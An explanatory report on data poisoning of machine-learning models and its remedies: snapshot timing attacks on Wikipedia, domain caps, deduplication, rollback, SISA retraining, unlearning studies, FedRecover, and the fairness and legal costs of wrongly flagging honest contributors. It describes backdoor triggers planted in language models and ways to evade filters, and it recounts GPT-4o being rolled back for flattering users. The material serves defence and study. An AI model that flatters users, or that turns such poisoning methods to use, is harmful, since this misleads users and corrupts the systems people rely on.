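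Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, copying them in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia did not block the attacker's accounts or limit their edits.

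Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to keep malicious edits out of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to reverse a malicious edit, so a randomly timed one would miss the snapshot in about 90% of cases (1 − 2.5 ÷ 24). Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and add corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Because this delays every edit, nobody has to decide which editors are suspicious. These figures come from past edits, not a trial. Carlini and colleagues report that they notified Wikipedia, but not that it adopted either remedy.

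Neither hashes nor delays solve the problem for ordinary web pages. A hash shows that a page hasn't changed since the maintainer first saw it, so a page that already contained a poisoned comment passes the check. A delay helps only if someone is looking for bad edits, as Wikipedia's volunteers do.

### Limits on domains and repeated text

Developers already remove some sites completely. For *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a model for European languages, the developers examined the most common domains in each language, blocked sites linked to propaganda, and removed sources with more than four subdomains, which they say usually contain spam. These rules were meant to improve text quality, and they provide little evidence of how well domain limits work against poisoning.

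Capping the number of pages taken from each domain would stop an attacker who has only one site. If a developer took at most 50 pages per domain, that attacker would supply fewer than the 100 documents that were too few to work in Souly and colleagues' tests. An attacker with five domains could supply 250. The same cap would discard 99.995% of an encyclopedia with a million articles, and it would not affect an attacker who leaves one comment on each of 250 sites.

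Blogging services are difficult to divide into sources. If the whole service counts as one source, all its writers share the 50-page limit. If each blog counts separately, an attacker can get around the limit by opening more blogs, often for free. The developer could make exceptions for large, well-run sites, but attackers would have more reason to plant text there.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, limits how often each passage appears instead of how much each person contributes. If a seller posts the same advert on 10,000 pages, the developer can keep just one copy. Honest writers lose little, because one copy of any text they repeat, such as a standard medicine warning, also remains.

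How well duplicate removal works depends on what the software compares. Graf and colleagues included a filter for duplicate documents, but it did not change how many poisoned pages survived, because the same comment under two different articles produces two different documents. Comparing paragraphs would catch exact copies of the comment, but an attacker can use a language model to write a new version for each page.

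Deduplication can also miss copies if it compares only part of the data at a time. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a family of Portuguese models for which duplicates were removed within each Common Crawl snapshot but not across snapshots. If a page stays online through ten snapshots, this method can leave ten copies of its text in the training data.

Even a thorough search for repeated passages would probably miss the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, because each had a different opening and different gibberish. The only text they all shared was the short trigger.

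## What if the model has already learned from the data?

Deleting the pill seller's reports from storage does not change the mail provider's spam filter if it has already learned from them. The filter is a neural network, a list of numbers that training adjusts thousands of times, with each adjustment starting from the result of the one before. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that every later adjustment therefore depends a little on every earlier example, and that there is no efficient way to work out how much any one example contributed. Models based on counts are an exception. F-Secure's server, for example, could subtract a client's counts from the total.

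Deleting the seller's reports keeps them out of tomorrow's filter if the provider trains each night's filter from scratch. But if it updates last night's filter with the day's reports, the deleted reports continue to influence later filters.

Rolling the model back to an earlier version usually takes the fewest resources. Full retraining is the most thorough remedy, but it often takes the most resources. Partial retraining and machine unlearning are meant to achieve the same result as full retraining with fewer resources.

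### Rolling back

Suppose the seller sent his first report on 3 March and the provider finds out on 20 March. The provider can restore the 2 March version of the filter within minutes, but that version wasn't trained on the honest reports of the past 17 days.

To do this, the provider needs account names to find the seller's first report, and dataset versions to see which nights' training included it. It also needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the first of those nights. If it has kept only the last seven filters, and all of them have learned from the seller, the provider has to rebuild an older one from an old version of the dataset. Sometimes nobody knows when the attack began, and *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason why a server in federated learning may be unable to roll back to a clean model.

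An operator can roll back a model without knowing which data caused the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, one of several scores that steer training. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

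No malicious users took part. The ratings came from ordinary users, so a filter for suspicious contributors would have had no attacker to find.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI reduced the problem without altering the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

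The tests before release had mostly gone well, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. Because OpenAI still had the old version, it could restore it when it became clear that the tests had missed the fault. Restoring the old version did not change the training process that had produced the fault, so OpenAI also said it would change how it collects and uses feedback.

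### Retraining all or part of the model

Retraining without the bad data removes its influence completely, as long as the operator has found all of it. The mail provider can do this in its routine nightly training, but a very large model may cost too much to retrain often.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a version that needs less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Like Levine and Feizi's partition method, it divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To remove an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contains it.

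SISA is designed to reduce the computation needed to delete people's data from a model when they ask a company to erase it. Bourtoule and colleagues require the retrained model to be one that could have resulted from training without the deleted data. They leave poisoning aside because defending against it doesn't require such a strict guarantee.

Suppose the provider divides its accounts among 20 parts of equal size and keeps all of an account's reports together. Removing the seller's account means retraining one part, or 5% of the total. If he has 20 accounts placed at random, some will share a part. The average number of parts affected by K accounts is

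S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 parts (S) and 20 accounts to remove (K), about 20 × (1 − 0.95^20) = 12.8 parts need retraining, which is 64% of the work of retraining them all. With 60 accounts, about 19 parts need retraining, so almost no work is saved. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the method helps only when there are fewer than about three removals per part.

As with Levine and Feizi's method, this works only if each account's reports stay in the same part. The provider could reduce retraining further by grouping new accounts, which are the most likely to be Sybils, in a few parts. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a similar grouping for people who are likely to request deletion, but warn that it could make predictions less fair.

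SISA also divides each part into slices. Training starts with one slice and adds the others in turn, and the operator saves a checkpoint before each addition. To remove an example, the operator goes back to the checkpoint saved just before the example's slice was added and retrains from there. For one example in a random position, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast, and the operator has to store all the checkpoints.

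With the data split into 20 parts of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight removals from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 removals from a set of house-number photographs, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. SISA did much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because each part contained too few examples of each class. It handled 39 removals only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. The drop was much smaller when training started from a model already trained on public data. In a test of this approach on another image collection, split into ten parts, the same measure fell by less than one point.

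### Unlearning when all the bad data is known

Machine unlearning alters the finished model directly to try to remove the influence of suspicious data. It needs no special preparation during training, but most methods for neural networks don't guarantee removal, so the operator has to test whether they worked.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The models were ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews.

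One attack was meant to make the image classifier worse overall. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images, in per cent, after ten passes through the data. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Method | How it works | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the poisoned model as it is | 81.67 | 69.62 |
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the remaining data | 87.71 | 86.69 |
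| SCRUB | Pushes the model away from its old answers on the poisoned data and keeps them on the rest | 85.48 | 84.15 |
| CFk | Continues training the last layers only | 71.20 | 63.80 |
| EUk | Retrains the last layers from scratch | 49.90 | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent | Reverses the training on the poisoned data | 10 | 10 |
| Full retraining | Trains without the poisoned data | 89.24 | 89.24 |

Three of these methods left the model less accurate than doing nothing. Continuing to train on the remaining data, the simplest method, came closest to full retraining. By Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures, SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy when there were 1,250 poisoned images, though they describe it as a failure against this attack.

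Gradient descent usually failed against attacks on particular inputs, even though the model's general accuracy stayed high. In one such attack, GPT-2 learned to give the attacker's answer for reviews containing a chosen word, such as "Disney". No method fully removed the effects of every attack, and methods that helped with the image classifier often did not help with GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also found a problem with the usual test of unlearning, which checks whether the model still fits the deleted examples suspiciously well. Most of the methods appeared to work by that test. The researchers then tried a more sensitive one. They added faint random noise to some examples before training and kept a record of it. After unlearning, the model's responses were still correlated with that noise. An operator who relied on the usual test could wrongly conclude that the data no longer influenced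 the model.

Attempts to undo the effects of poisoned examples may have failed for two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so reversing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They also seem to move it in a direction that ordinary examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data doesn't move it back. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations, but large neural networks may behave differently.

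### When some of the bad data is still hidden

An operator rarely knows about every poisoned example. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the operator has found between 10% and 100% of them. In the main backdoor test, they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, by adding a small white patch to each and changing its label.

Full retraining without the known poisoned examples did not weaken the backdoor until the researchers had identified at least 80% of the poison. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remained, or 0.2% of the dataset. SISA has the same limitation, because it retrains on whatever the operator has not deleted. If the provider finds 12 of the seller's 20 accounts and retrains without their data, the new filter may still learn the same fault from the other eight.

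One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did much better. It finds the parameters that matter far more to the known poisoned examples than to the remaining data, and shrinks them. SSD disabled the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. But it lowered accuracy by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the model had started at 90.52%, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

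SSD failed completely in a second test, in which half the cats were labelled "dog" and half the dogs "cat". The backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, but the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many, so SSD had no small group to shrink. Retraining gave steadily better results in this test as the researchers identified more of the wrong labels.

SSD was also one of the methods that did not fully remove the poison in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, even though it had the complete list. The attacks probably explain the difference. A white patch always looks the same, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues used subtle changes that varied from image to image.

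Goel and colleagues assumed that the known examples were a random sample of all the poisoned ones. That is realistic if the operator has inspected a random part of the dataset, but a filter tends to find the most obvious examples, which may be a poor guide to the others. They also assumed that every flag was correct. If the provider wrongly flagged the pharmacist's reports and used SSD to unlearn them, it could weaken the parameters the model uses to recognise genuine mail about medicines.

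Later work has reduced the side effects. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified SSD to cope better with outliers when only part of the poison is known, and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But some methods have done less well in later tests. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reported that its method restored much of a model's performance even when half of the training labels were wrong. When *MUBox* (2025) tested the method on ResNet-18, accuracy fell when the number of wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *MUBox* also found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of poisoning and the setting. Its tests assumed that the operator had identified all the poisoned data.

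The results from 2026 are still mixed. *BackFlush* (2026) adds extra data to a language model and then removes that data's influence, which also removes existing backdoors. It reports an attack success rate of about 1% and an accuracy of about 99% on clean inputs. These are the developers' own figures, and independent tests would be more convincing. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when the operator knows less than 80% of the bad data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that, even without poisoning, unlearned models were more likely than retrained models to recognise slightly altered versions of the deleted examples.

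Attackers can also exploit the repair process. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned data designed to make unlearning so inaccurate that it triggers full retraining, which unlearning is meant to avoid. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues show that a deletion request can be part of an attack. The attacker first adds examples that barely affect the model, then later asks for some of them to be removed.

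### Recovering a federated model

Retraining is especially awkward in federated learning, because every honest client would have to repeat its work. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to avoid most of this repeated work. During the original training, the server stores every version of the model and every client's updates. Once a detector identifies the malicious clients, the server retrains from the initial model without them. It estimates most of the honest clients' updates instead of requesting new ones.

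It can't simply reuse the old updates, because the clients calculated them for a model that the attackers had already altered. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the recovered model was little better than guessing. FedRecover therefore adjusts each stored update:

estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − original model)

Here H estimates how the client's update changes when the model changes. Small errors can build up over many rounds, so the server asks clients for real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. It also asks a client for a real update whenever the estimate looks too large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, each client gets about 222 regular requests, which saves it about 89% of the work.

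In one test with handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and their backdoor worked every time. After recovery with FedRecover, the backdoor worked 1% of the time and the model misclassified 7% of ordinary images, the same results as full retraining. FedRecover saved clients an average of 88% of the work of full retraining. Its results stayed close to those of full retraining when the detector made mistakes, except when the server used plain averaging and the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers.

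FedRecover requires the server to store each client's updates. This took at most 200 GB in Cao and colleagues' experiments, but they estimate it would take about 100 TB for a small image model with a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. The stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server later. And because the server needs each client's update separately, FedRecover is incompatible with secure aggregation.

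### Why late detection costs more

The longer bad data goes unnoticed, the more training on honest users' data a rollback discards. Suppose a provider using SISA adds reports in order of arrival, in 50 slices. By Bourtoule and colleagues' formula, removing data from the last slice takes about 4% of the work of retraining that part of the model from scratch. This rises to about 75% if the attack began halfway through, and to 100% if it began in the first slice.

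The best response therefore depends on when the provider finds out and what records it still has.

| What the provider knows, and when | Reasonable response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports look suspicious before training | Quarantine them, then release or delete them | Delay, and time for checking |
| The seller is discovered the next morning | Restore yesterday's filter and delete his reports before the next training | One day without new learning |
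| The seller is discovered after three weeks, with complete records | Use an old filter while retraining without his reports | Computing time, and three weeks of wrong decisions |
| Only some of his accounts are known | Restore a filter from before the attack and keep searching before retraining | Out-of-date filter in the meantime |
| The old filters and account names are gone | Try unlearning on a copy, or rebuild from trusted data | Lower accuracy, or most of the dataset |

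Quarantine also takes time. The detector described earlier flagged 1,089 reports, and checking them at 30 seconds each would take about nine hours. That might be more work than retraining a spam filter that retrains overnight anyway, but it is much less than retraining a model that takes three weeks to train.

Fixing the filters after training takes more than computing time. The provider has to find out which filters used the reports, remove their influence from each filter still in use, and test whether the fault has gone. It can't recover messages that the filters have already handled wrongly. If it quarantines the reports before training, no filter learns from them, and deleting them is enough.

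Quarantine holds only the reports that the detector flags, so a careful seller's reports may go straight into training. The provider therefore still needs to keep its old filters, its dataset versions and the account name on every report.

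## What happens to honest contributors who are flagged?

When a filter wrongly flags an honest contributor, the model loses her data, and often nobody tells her. These errors often affect people whose data is unusual, so the error rate can be high for a small group even when it is low overall. If wrong flags fell on people at random, losing their data would make little difference to a large dataset. The amount of harm varies a lot between studies, and a few found a benefit.

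### Why wrong flags fall on the same people

A detector treats data as suspicious when it differs from most of what the operator has collected, so it can flag honest contributors whose data is unusual. Someone who writes in a rare dialect uses words and grammar that seldom appear in the collected data, and an unusual device sends unusual readings. A person with a minority opinion rates a product differently from most buyers, and an expert may do the same because they know something other buyers don't. A newcomer has no history of normal reports to offset one odd one. Most of the 20 clients that F-Secure investigated were likewise doing rare but harmless work.

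The same problem arises in federated learning. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) concludes that defences based on the distance between updates are unsuitable when clients' data differs.

A filter can remove a group without using any information about group membership. Schelter and Stoyanovich, in *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines*, give the example of software that converts names into lists of numbers learned from a large body of text. The software may have no list for rare non-Western names. If the next step deletes records that lack a list, it removes people from particular ethnic groups.

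### A small case

Suppose the mail provider has 10,000 honest users, 500 of whom (5%) are pharmacists. The detector flags 10% of the pharmacists, which is 50 people, and 1% of the other 9,500 users, which is 95. Pharmacists therefore make up 50 of the 145 honest users flagged, or about 34%.

The overall rate of wrong flags is only 1.45%, so a provider that checks only the total will probably be satisfied.

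The gap grows if the provider repeats the check every month and bans whoever it flags. If each month's flags are independent, 72% of the pharmacists are banned within a year (1 − 0.9^12), compared with 11% of the other users. The pharmacists' share of the remaining honest users falls from 5% to 1.6%. If the detector is also retrained on the remaining users' reports, a pharmacist's reports will stand out even more the following year. Real flags would probably not be independent, since the same few pharmacists might trigger the detector every time. Fewer people would then be banned, but those few would have little chance of avoiding it.

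### Filters and varieties of English

Developers of language models filter web text to remove pages that are offensive, badly written or in the wrong language. The results show, on a large scale, how filtering affects honest writers whose text is unusual, though these filters aren't meant to catch attackers.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a list of banned words used to filter C4, a public collection of web pages. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A classifier trained on tweets labeled the variety of English in each document.

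Newer filters show a similar pattern. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. These results are harder to interpret than those for older filters because the comparison uses average scores, which don't show what share of the texts a developer would lose.

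Deas and colleagues used the same type of classifier to find the texts, and it makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked some of the C4 documents that it had marked as African American Language. They found features of the language in 45% of the documents marked with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those marked with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a filter should reject. If the texts in the filter test included similar junk, some of the difference between the two varieties came from the junk rather than from dialect.

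Filters can also remove pages from some regions more often than others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had made them, then applied ten filters to other pages from the same sites. One filter, meant to keep only English pages, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page connected with Eastern Asia as one connected with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but contained names of people, places or products that the software mistook for another language. Sites from Eastern Asia were also more likely to sell products, but Asian pages still scored lowest on all the English filters after Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic.

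Two of their other results were more reassuring. They found no significant link between a country's wealth and its filter scores. They also found that the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although they had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages.

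### Hospitals with unusual patients

In federated learning, an honest contributor with unusual data may be a whole hospital. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested robust aggregation on medical data from real groups of four to six hospitals or regions. In the tests below, every contributor was honest, but the server used rules designed to withstand one attacker.

The table shows results for heart disease records from four hospitals and skin images from six centres. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over lesion types for the skin images. The last column compares a hospital's influence on the model with an equal share, so 0.5 means half the influence it would have in a plain average. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from a reference point instead of discarding them.

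| Data | Rule | Average accuracy | Accuracy at worst-served hospital | Least influential hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Plain average | 70.9 | 66.6 | All equal |
| Heart | Median | 72.8 | 69.8 | Switzerland, 0.49 |
| Heart | Centred clipping | 73.4 | 70.7 | Switzerland, 0.64 |
| Skin | Plain average | 49.6 | 43.8 | All equal |
| Skin | Median | 44.3 | 37.1 | Largest centre, 0.48 |
| Skin | Multi-Krum | 48.0 | 36.8 | Fourth-largest centre, 0.00 |
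| Skin | Centred clipping | 49.4 | 43.5 | Largest centre, 0.83 |

The Swiss hospital, which had only 30 patients in the training data, lost about half its influence under the median. But the model became more accurate, even at the hospital where it performed worst.

The median did more harm on the skin images, where it reduced the influence of the largest centre because that centre's updates differed most from the others. That centre held 53% of the training images. Multi-Krum completely excluded another centre and its 1,807 training images. Small size mattered less than unusual updates in these tests, and the smallest centre benefited from a related rule, the geometric median, which raised accuracy on its own patients from 76.6% to 91.3%.

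Centred clipping did almost no harm on any of the datasets, which supports limiting unusual contributors instead of removing them.

Malkani also measured what a hospital loses when it is left out of training. In the worst cases, accuracy on its own patients fell by 34.4 percentage points for the heart data and 42.0 points for the skin data. A server that permanently excludes an honest hospital could cause a similar loss. These tests used simple models, and some hospitals had very few test patients (16 in Switzerland), so the figures may not hold for other groups of hospitals.

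### Automatic cleaning and fairness

In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues compared how often software flagged records about people of different sex, race and age. The software looked for missing values, outliers and wrong labels in five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, which had between 1,000 and 378,817 records each.

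Disadvantaged groups had more missing values in four of six comparisons. The software usually flagged the privileged group more often for suspected wrong labels, and the results for outliers depended on the detection method. Guha and colleagues concluded that flags did not generally follow group membership, so a disparity like the pharmacists' tenfold rate is worth checking for but is not the general pattern.

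They then trained and tested 26,400 models to see how repairs affected two measures of fairness. Equal opportunity compares recall between groups. If a lender's model approves 80% of creditworthy men and 70% of creditworthy women, the gap is ten percentage points. Predictive parity compares precision, which here is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. The table shows how often each type of repair changed these gaps, as a percentage of the combinations of data, model and method tested.

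| Repair | Measure | Less fair | No clear change | Fairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing values | Equal opportunity | 37.0 | 48.1 | 14.8 |
| Fill in missing values | Predictive parity | 22.2 | 47.2 | 30.6 |
| Replace outliers | Equal opportunity | 48.7 | 47.6 | 3.7 |
| Replace outliers | Predictive parity | 23.8 | 61.4 | 14.8 |
| Reverse suspect labels | Equal opportunity | 4.8 | 14.3 | 81.0 |
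| Reverse suspect labels | Predictive parity | 47.6 | 19.0 | 33.3 |

Replacing outliers was the worst choice, and it also reduced accuracy in 47.6% of combinations while improving it in only 22.2%. Reversing suspect labels improved equal opportunity in 17 of 21 combinations but often made predictive parity worse. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters for the task before judging whether a repair helped.

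The study is about correcting records and has less evidence on deleting them. For missing values, however, it does compare the two, because the unrepaired version left incomplete records out of the training data. Filling in the gaps was less fair than deleting the records in 37.0% of combinations, by the equal opportunity measure.

Even a detector that flags groups at similar rates can lead to uneven results, perhaps because it misses errors that mainly affect minorities. An operator should compare the finished model's errors between groups as well as the number of flags. In 37 of 40 cases, at least one cleaning method did not make the model less fair, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy.

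The order of the steps can also affect fairness. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) combined removal of poisoned data, ordinary cleaning and a correction for unfairness. On one dataset, the result was fairer when the correction came last, because the earlier steps can change the balance between groups.

### Turning a rule against honest users

The simplest way for an attacker to get honest contributors removed is to report them falsely. If a provider suspends any account that three others report, anyone with three accounts can get a competitor suspended.

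An attacker can get honest contributors flagged by imitating them, without filing a complaint. If someone sends bad data that resembles a group's honest data, the detector may start to flag the whole group. A rule that penalises contributors for being too alike, as FoolsGold does, may also penalise an honest user whom someone else copies.

An attacker may be able to harm honest contributors without getting them flagged. Malkani tested an attack whose updates stayed within the normal range of honest ones. On the heart data, the attack lowered the result for the worst-served honest hospital by 0.3 points when the server used a plain average and by 9.5 points when it used the median. The median was meant to protect the hospitals, but it made this attack much worse for one of them, and most of the damage did not show in the overall average.

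Operators can make complaints harder to misuse by treating them as a reason to look for other evidence, not as proof. They can also give less weight to complaints from people whose past complaints were false, and avoid permanent penalties based on the number of complaints.

### Remedies

The provider could set a separate threshold for pharmacists so that the detector flags 1% of them, as it does for everyone else. The detector would then wrongly flag five pharmacists instead of 50. But a pill seller who can pass as a pharmacist would also get the more lenient threshold.

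The best case for separate thresholds comes from multilingual text. *propella-1* (2026) compared six languages in a web dataset built with the same software and found large differences in quality scores and the amount of commercial content. It concludes that one threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others, though it infers this from the scores and did not test separate thresholds. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that filters derived from English ones did as well as filters built for many languages, with no bias towards English. But scores shifted for languages outside the training data, so a shared threshold could still remove too much of their text.

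Software can detect a text's language, but a mail provider doesn't usually know which users are pharmacists. An operator that does have such information can use mlinspect, a tool described by Schelter and Stoyanovich, to track how each processing step changes each group's share of the data. If pharmacists fall from 5% of the data to 2% at one step, the operator knows which step to examine.

**Temporary measures.** In the small case above, a permanent ban removed 72% of the pharmacists in a year. If a flag excluded someone for only one month, about 10% of the pharmacists would be missing at any time. F-Secure's three-month trial, which discarded submissions without banning clients, comes closest to real evidence for this approach.

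If the provider notifies flagged users, honest ones may be able to explain the problem or fix a faulty app. However, attackers will also learn that the provider has noticed them. The provider can reduce this risk by naming the type of problem without revealing the exact threshold.

Appeals correct some mistakes, but only for people who know about the decision and have time to contest it. Suppose 40% of the 95 ordinary users who were wrongly flagged appeal successfully, but only 10% of the 50 pharmacists do. Then 57 ordinary users and 45 pharmacists are still wrongly flagged, and the pharmacists' share of the mistakes has risen from 34% to 44%.

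A reviewer who checks a random sample of removals also finds mistakes that nobody complained about. If the sample turns up 50 honest accounts, about 17 should belong to pharmacists, compared with two or three if all honest users were equally likely to be flagged. Even a small audit would reveal a difference that large. Audits require the provider to keep removed data for a while, and reviewers' time limits how much they can check.

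Neither Guha and colleagues nor Malkani tested notices, appeals or audits, so the case for these three rests mainly on reasoning like this.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) gives users some of these remedies when a company restricts what they post. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A hosting service must give a user clear and specific reasons if it removes, hides or demotes her content, restricts payments, or suspends her service or account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, any use of automation in the decision, and how she can challenge it. It doesn't have to send reasons if it has no electronic contact details for her, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material, as many of the pill seller's adverts would be.

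Article 20 also gives users a right to complain to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Most small companies are exempt from this article, and the Act's introductory text excludes email services from the category of online platforms. Under Article 23, if someone frequently submits clearly unfounded reports, the platform must, after a warning, stop processing that person's reports for a reasonable period.

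Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. When an operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

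The next table applies both laws to four cases in which software alone makes the decision. Courts could decide the less certain cases differently.

| Decision | Must the operator give reasons under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act? | Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a public product review for breaking the site's terms | Yes | Only if this significantly affects the writer |
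| Suspend the writer's account for the same reason | Yes | Possibly, for example if she earns her living through it |
| Stop giving work to a paid annotator | Probably not, unless it also suspends an account on a hosting service | Probably, if she depends on the income |
| Keep a review on display but leave it out of training | No | Rarely |

The last case matters most for training data. Leaving a review out of a training set doesn't hide it, and the writer can still use her account, so the decision isn't among the restrictions listed in Article 17. An operator may also exclude data merely because it is statistically unusual, without claiming that it is illegal or breaks any terms. Article 22 rarely applies either, because losing a little influence over a spam filter is much less serious than being refused credit. These decisions may seriously affect pharmacists as a group, even though each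 one has little effect on an individual pharmacist.

Someone whose page a crawler collected has even less protection under the Digital Services Act. The model's developer doesn't host the page at their request, so it doesn't have to tell them why it left the page out of the training data.

Other parts of the GDPR still apply. The pharmacist can ask the mail provider for her personal data, which would probably include a suspicion score linked to her account, and can ask it to correct inaccurate data. But she would first need to suspect that such a score exists. The GDPR also gives her several ways to object to the use of her data, but no right to make a company train on it.

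## Which responses should be automatic, and which should people choose?

Software can pause a suspicious contributor on fairly weak evidence, because a mistaken pause does little harm and is easy to end. A permanent ban needs much stronger evidence, so it usually makes sense for a person to review the case first. But reviewers are slow, and they miss most examples of some kinds of poisoned data, so human review doesn't always lead to a better decision.

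### Program, playbook or reviewer

The table compares the three arrangements for the mail provider: a program that works out its own response, a playbook people wrote beforehand, and a reviewer who decides each case. Each review is assumed to take five minutes.

| | Program | Playbook | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Milliseconds | Milliseconds | Five minutes, plus time in the queue |
| Volume | Millions of cases a day | Millions of cases a day | About 96 cases in an eight-hour day |
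| Consistency | Treats like cases alike until it learns something new | Treats like cases alike until someone edits the rule | Varies between reviewers, and perhaps over one reviewer's day |
| New kinds of attack | May adapt, but may also learn from the attackers | Misses them until someone writes a rule | May notice something odd that no rule mentions |
| Accountability | Hard to say why an account got a weight of 0.3 | Anyone with access can read the rule and question its author | A named person decided, but may not have recorded why |

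Consistency helps only if the rule is right. A playbook with a bad rule for pharmacists leads to the same mistake with every pharmacist, while a careless reviewer makes scattered mistakes that a colleague might catch.

A program that learns its responses from contributors' data is another model that an attacker can poison. If the provider's software gives an account more weight whenever other accounts agree with its reports, the pill seller can open ten accounts that agree with each other. Marchal and colleagues point out that attackers have far fewer chances to poison a detector if the operator retrains it every six months instead of every day.

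Facebook automated its responses, but people wrote the rules for them. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes software that checked everything users read or wrote on the site. By March 2011, it ran 25 billion checks a day, and up to 650,000 a second. Trained classifiers estimated how likely it was that an account was fake or a link was harmful. Analysts wrote the rules that turned these scores into responses, such as blocking an action, asking the user to prove their identity or disabling the account. Under one published rule, a private message with a link went to the recipient's spam folder if the fake-account score was above 0.41 and the bad-link score was above 0.74.

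The choice of response also depends on who is behind the unwanted message. Facebook returned hijacked accounts to their owners, deleted fake ones, and gave advice to real people who annoyed others, for example by sending friend requests to strangers. A single suspicion score can't separate these cases, and it can't separate the mail provider's cases of the seller, the faulty app and the pharmacist either.

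Because the people who write a playbook can't foresee every attack, Facebook let analysts load new rules without restarting the system. Analysts could also test a rule by exempting a small group of users from it. For example, if certain friend requests were classified as unwanted, analysts could check how many of them the exempt users rejected. Stein and colleagues explain how the system worked but not how often it was wrong, so their paper is better evidence that such a system can run at Facebook's scale than that it treated users correctly.

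### A thousand alerts

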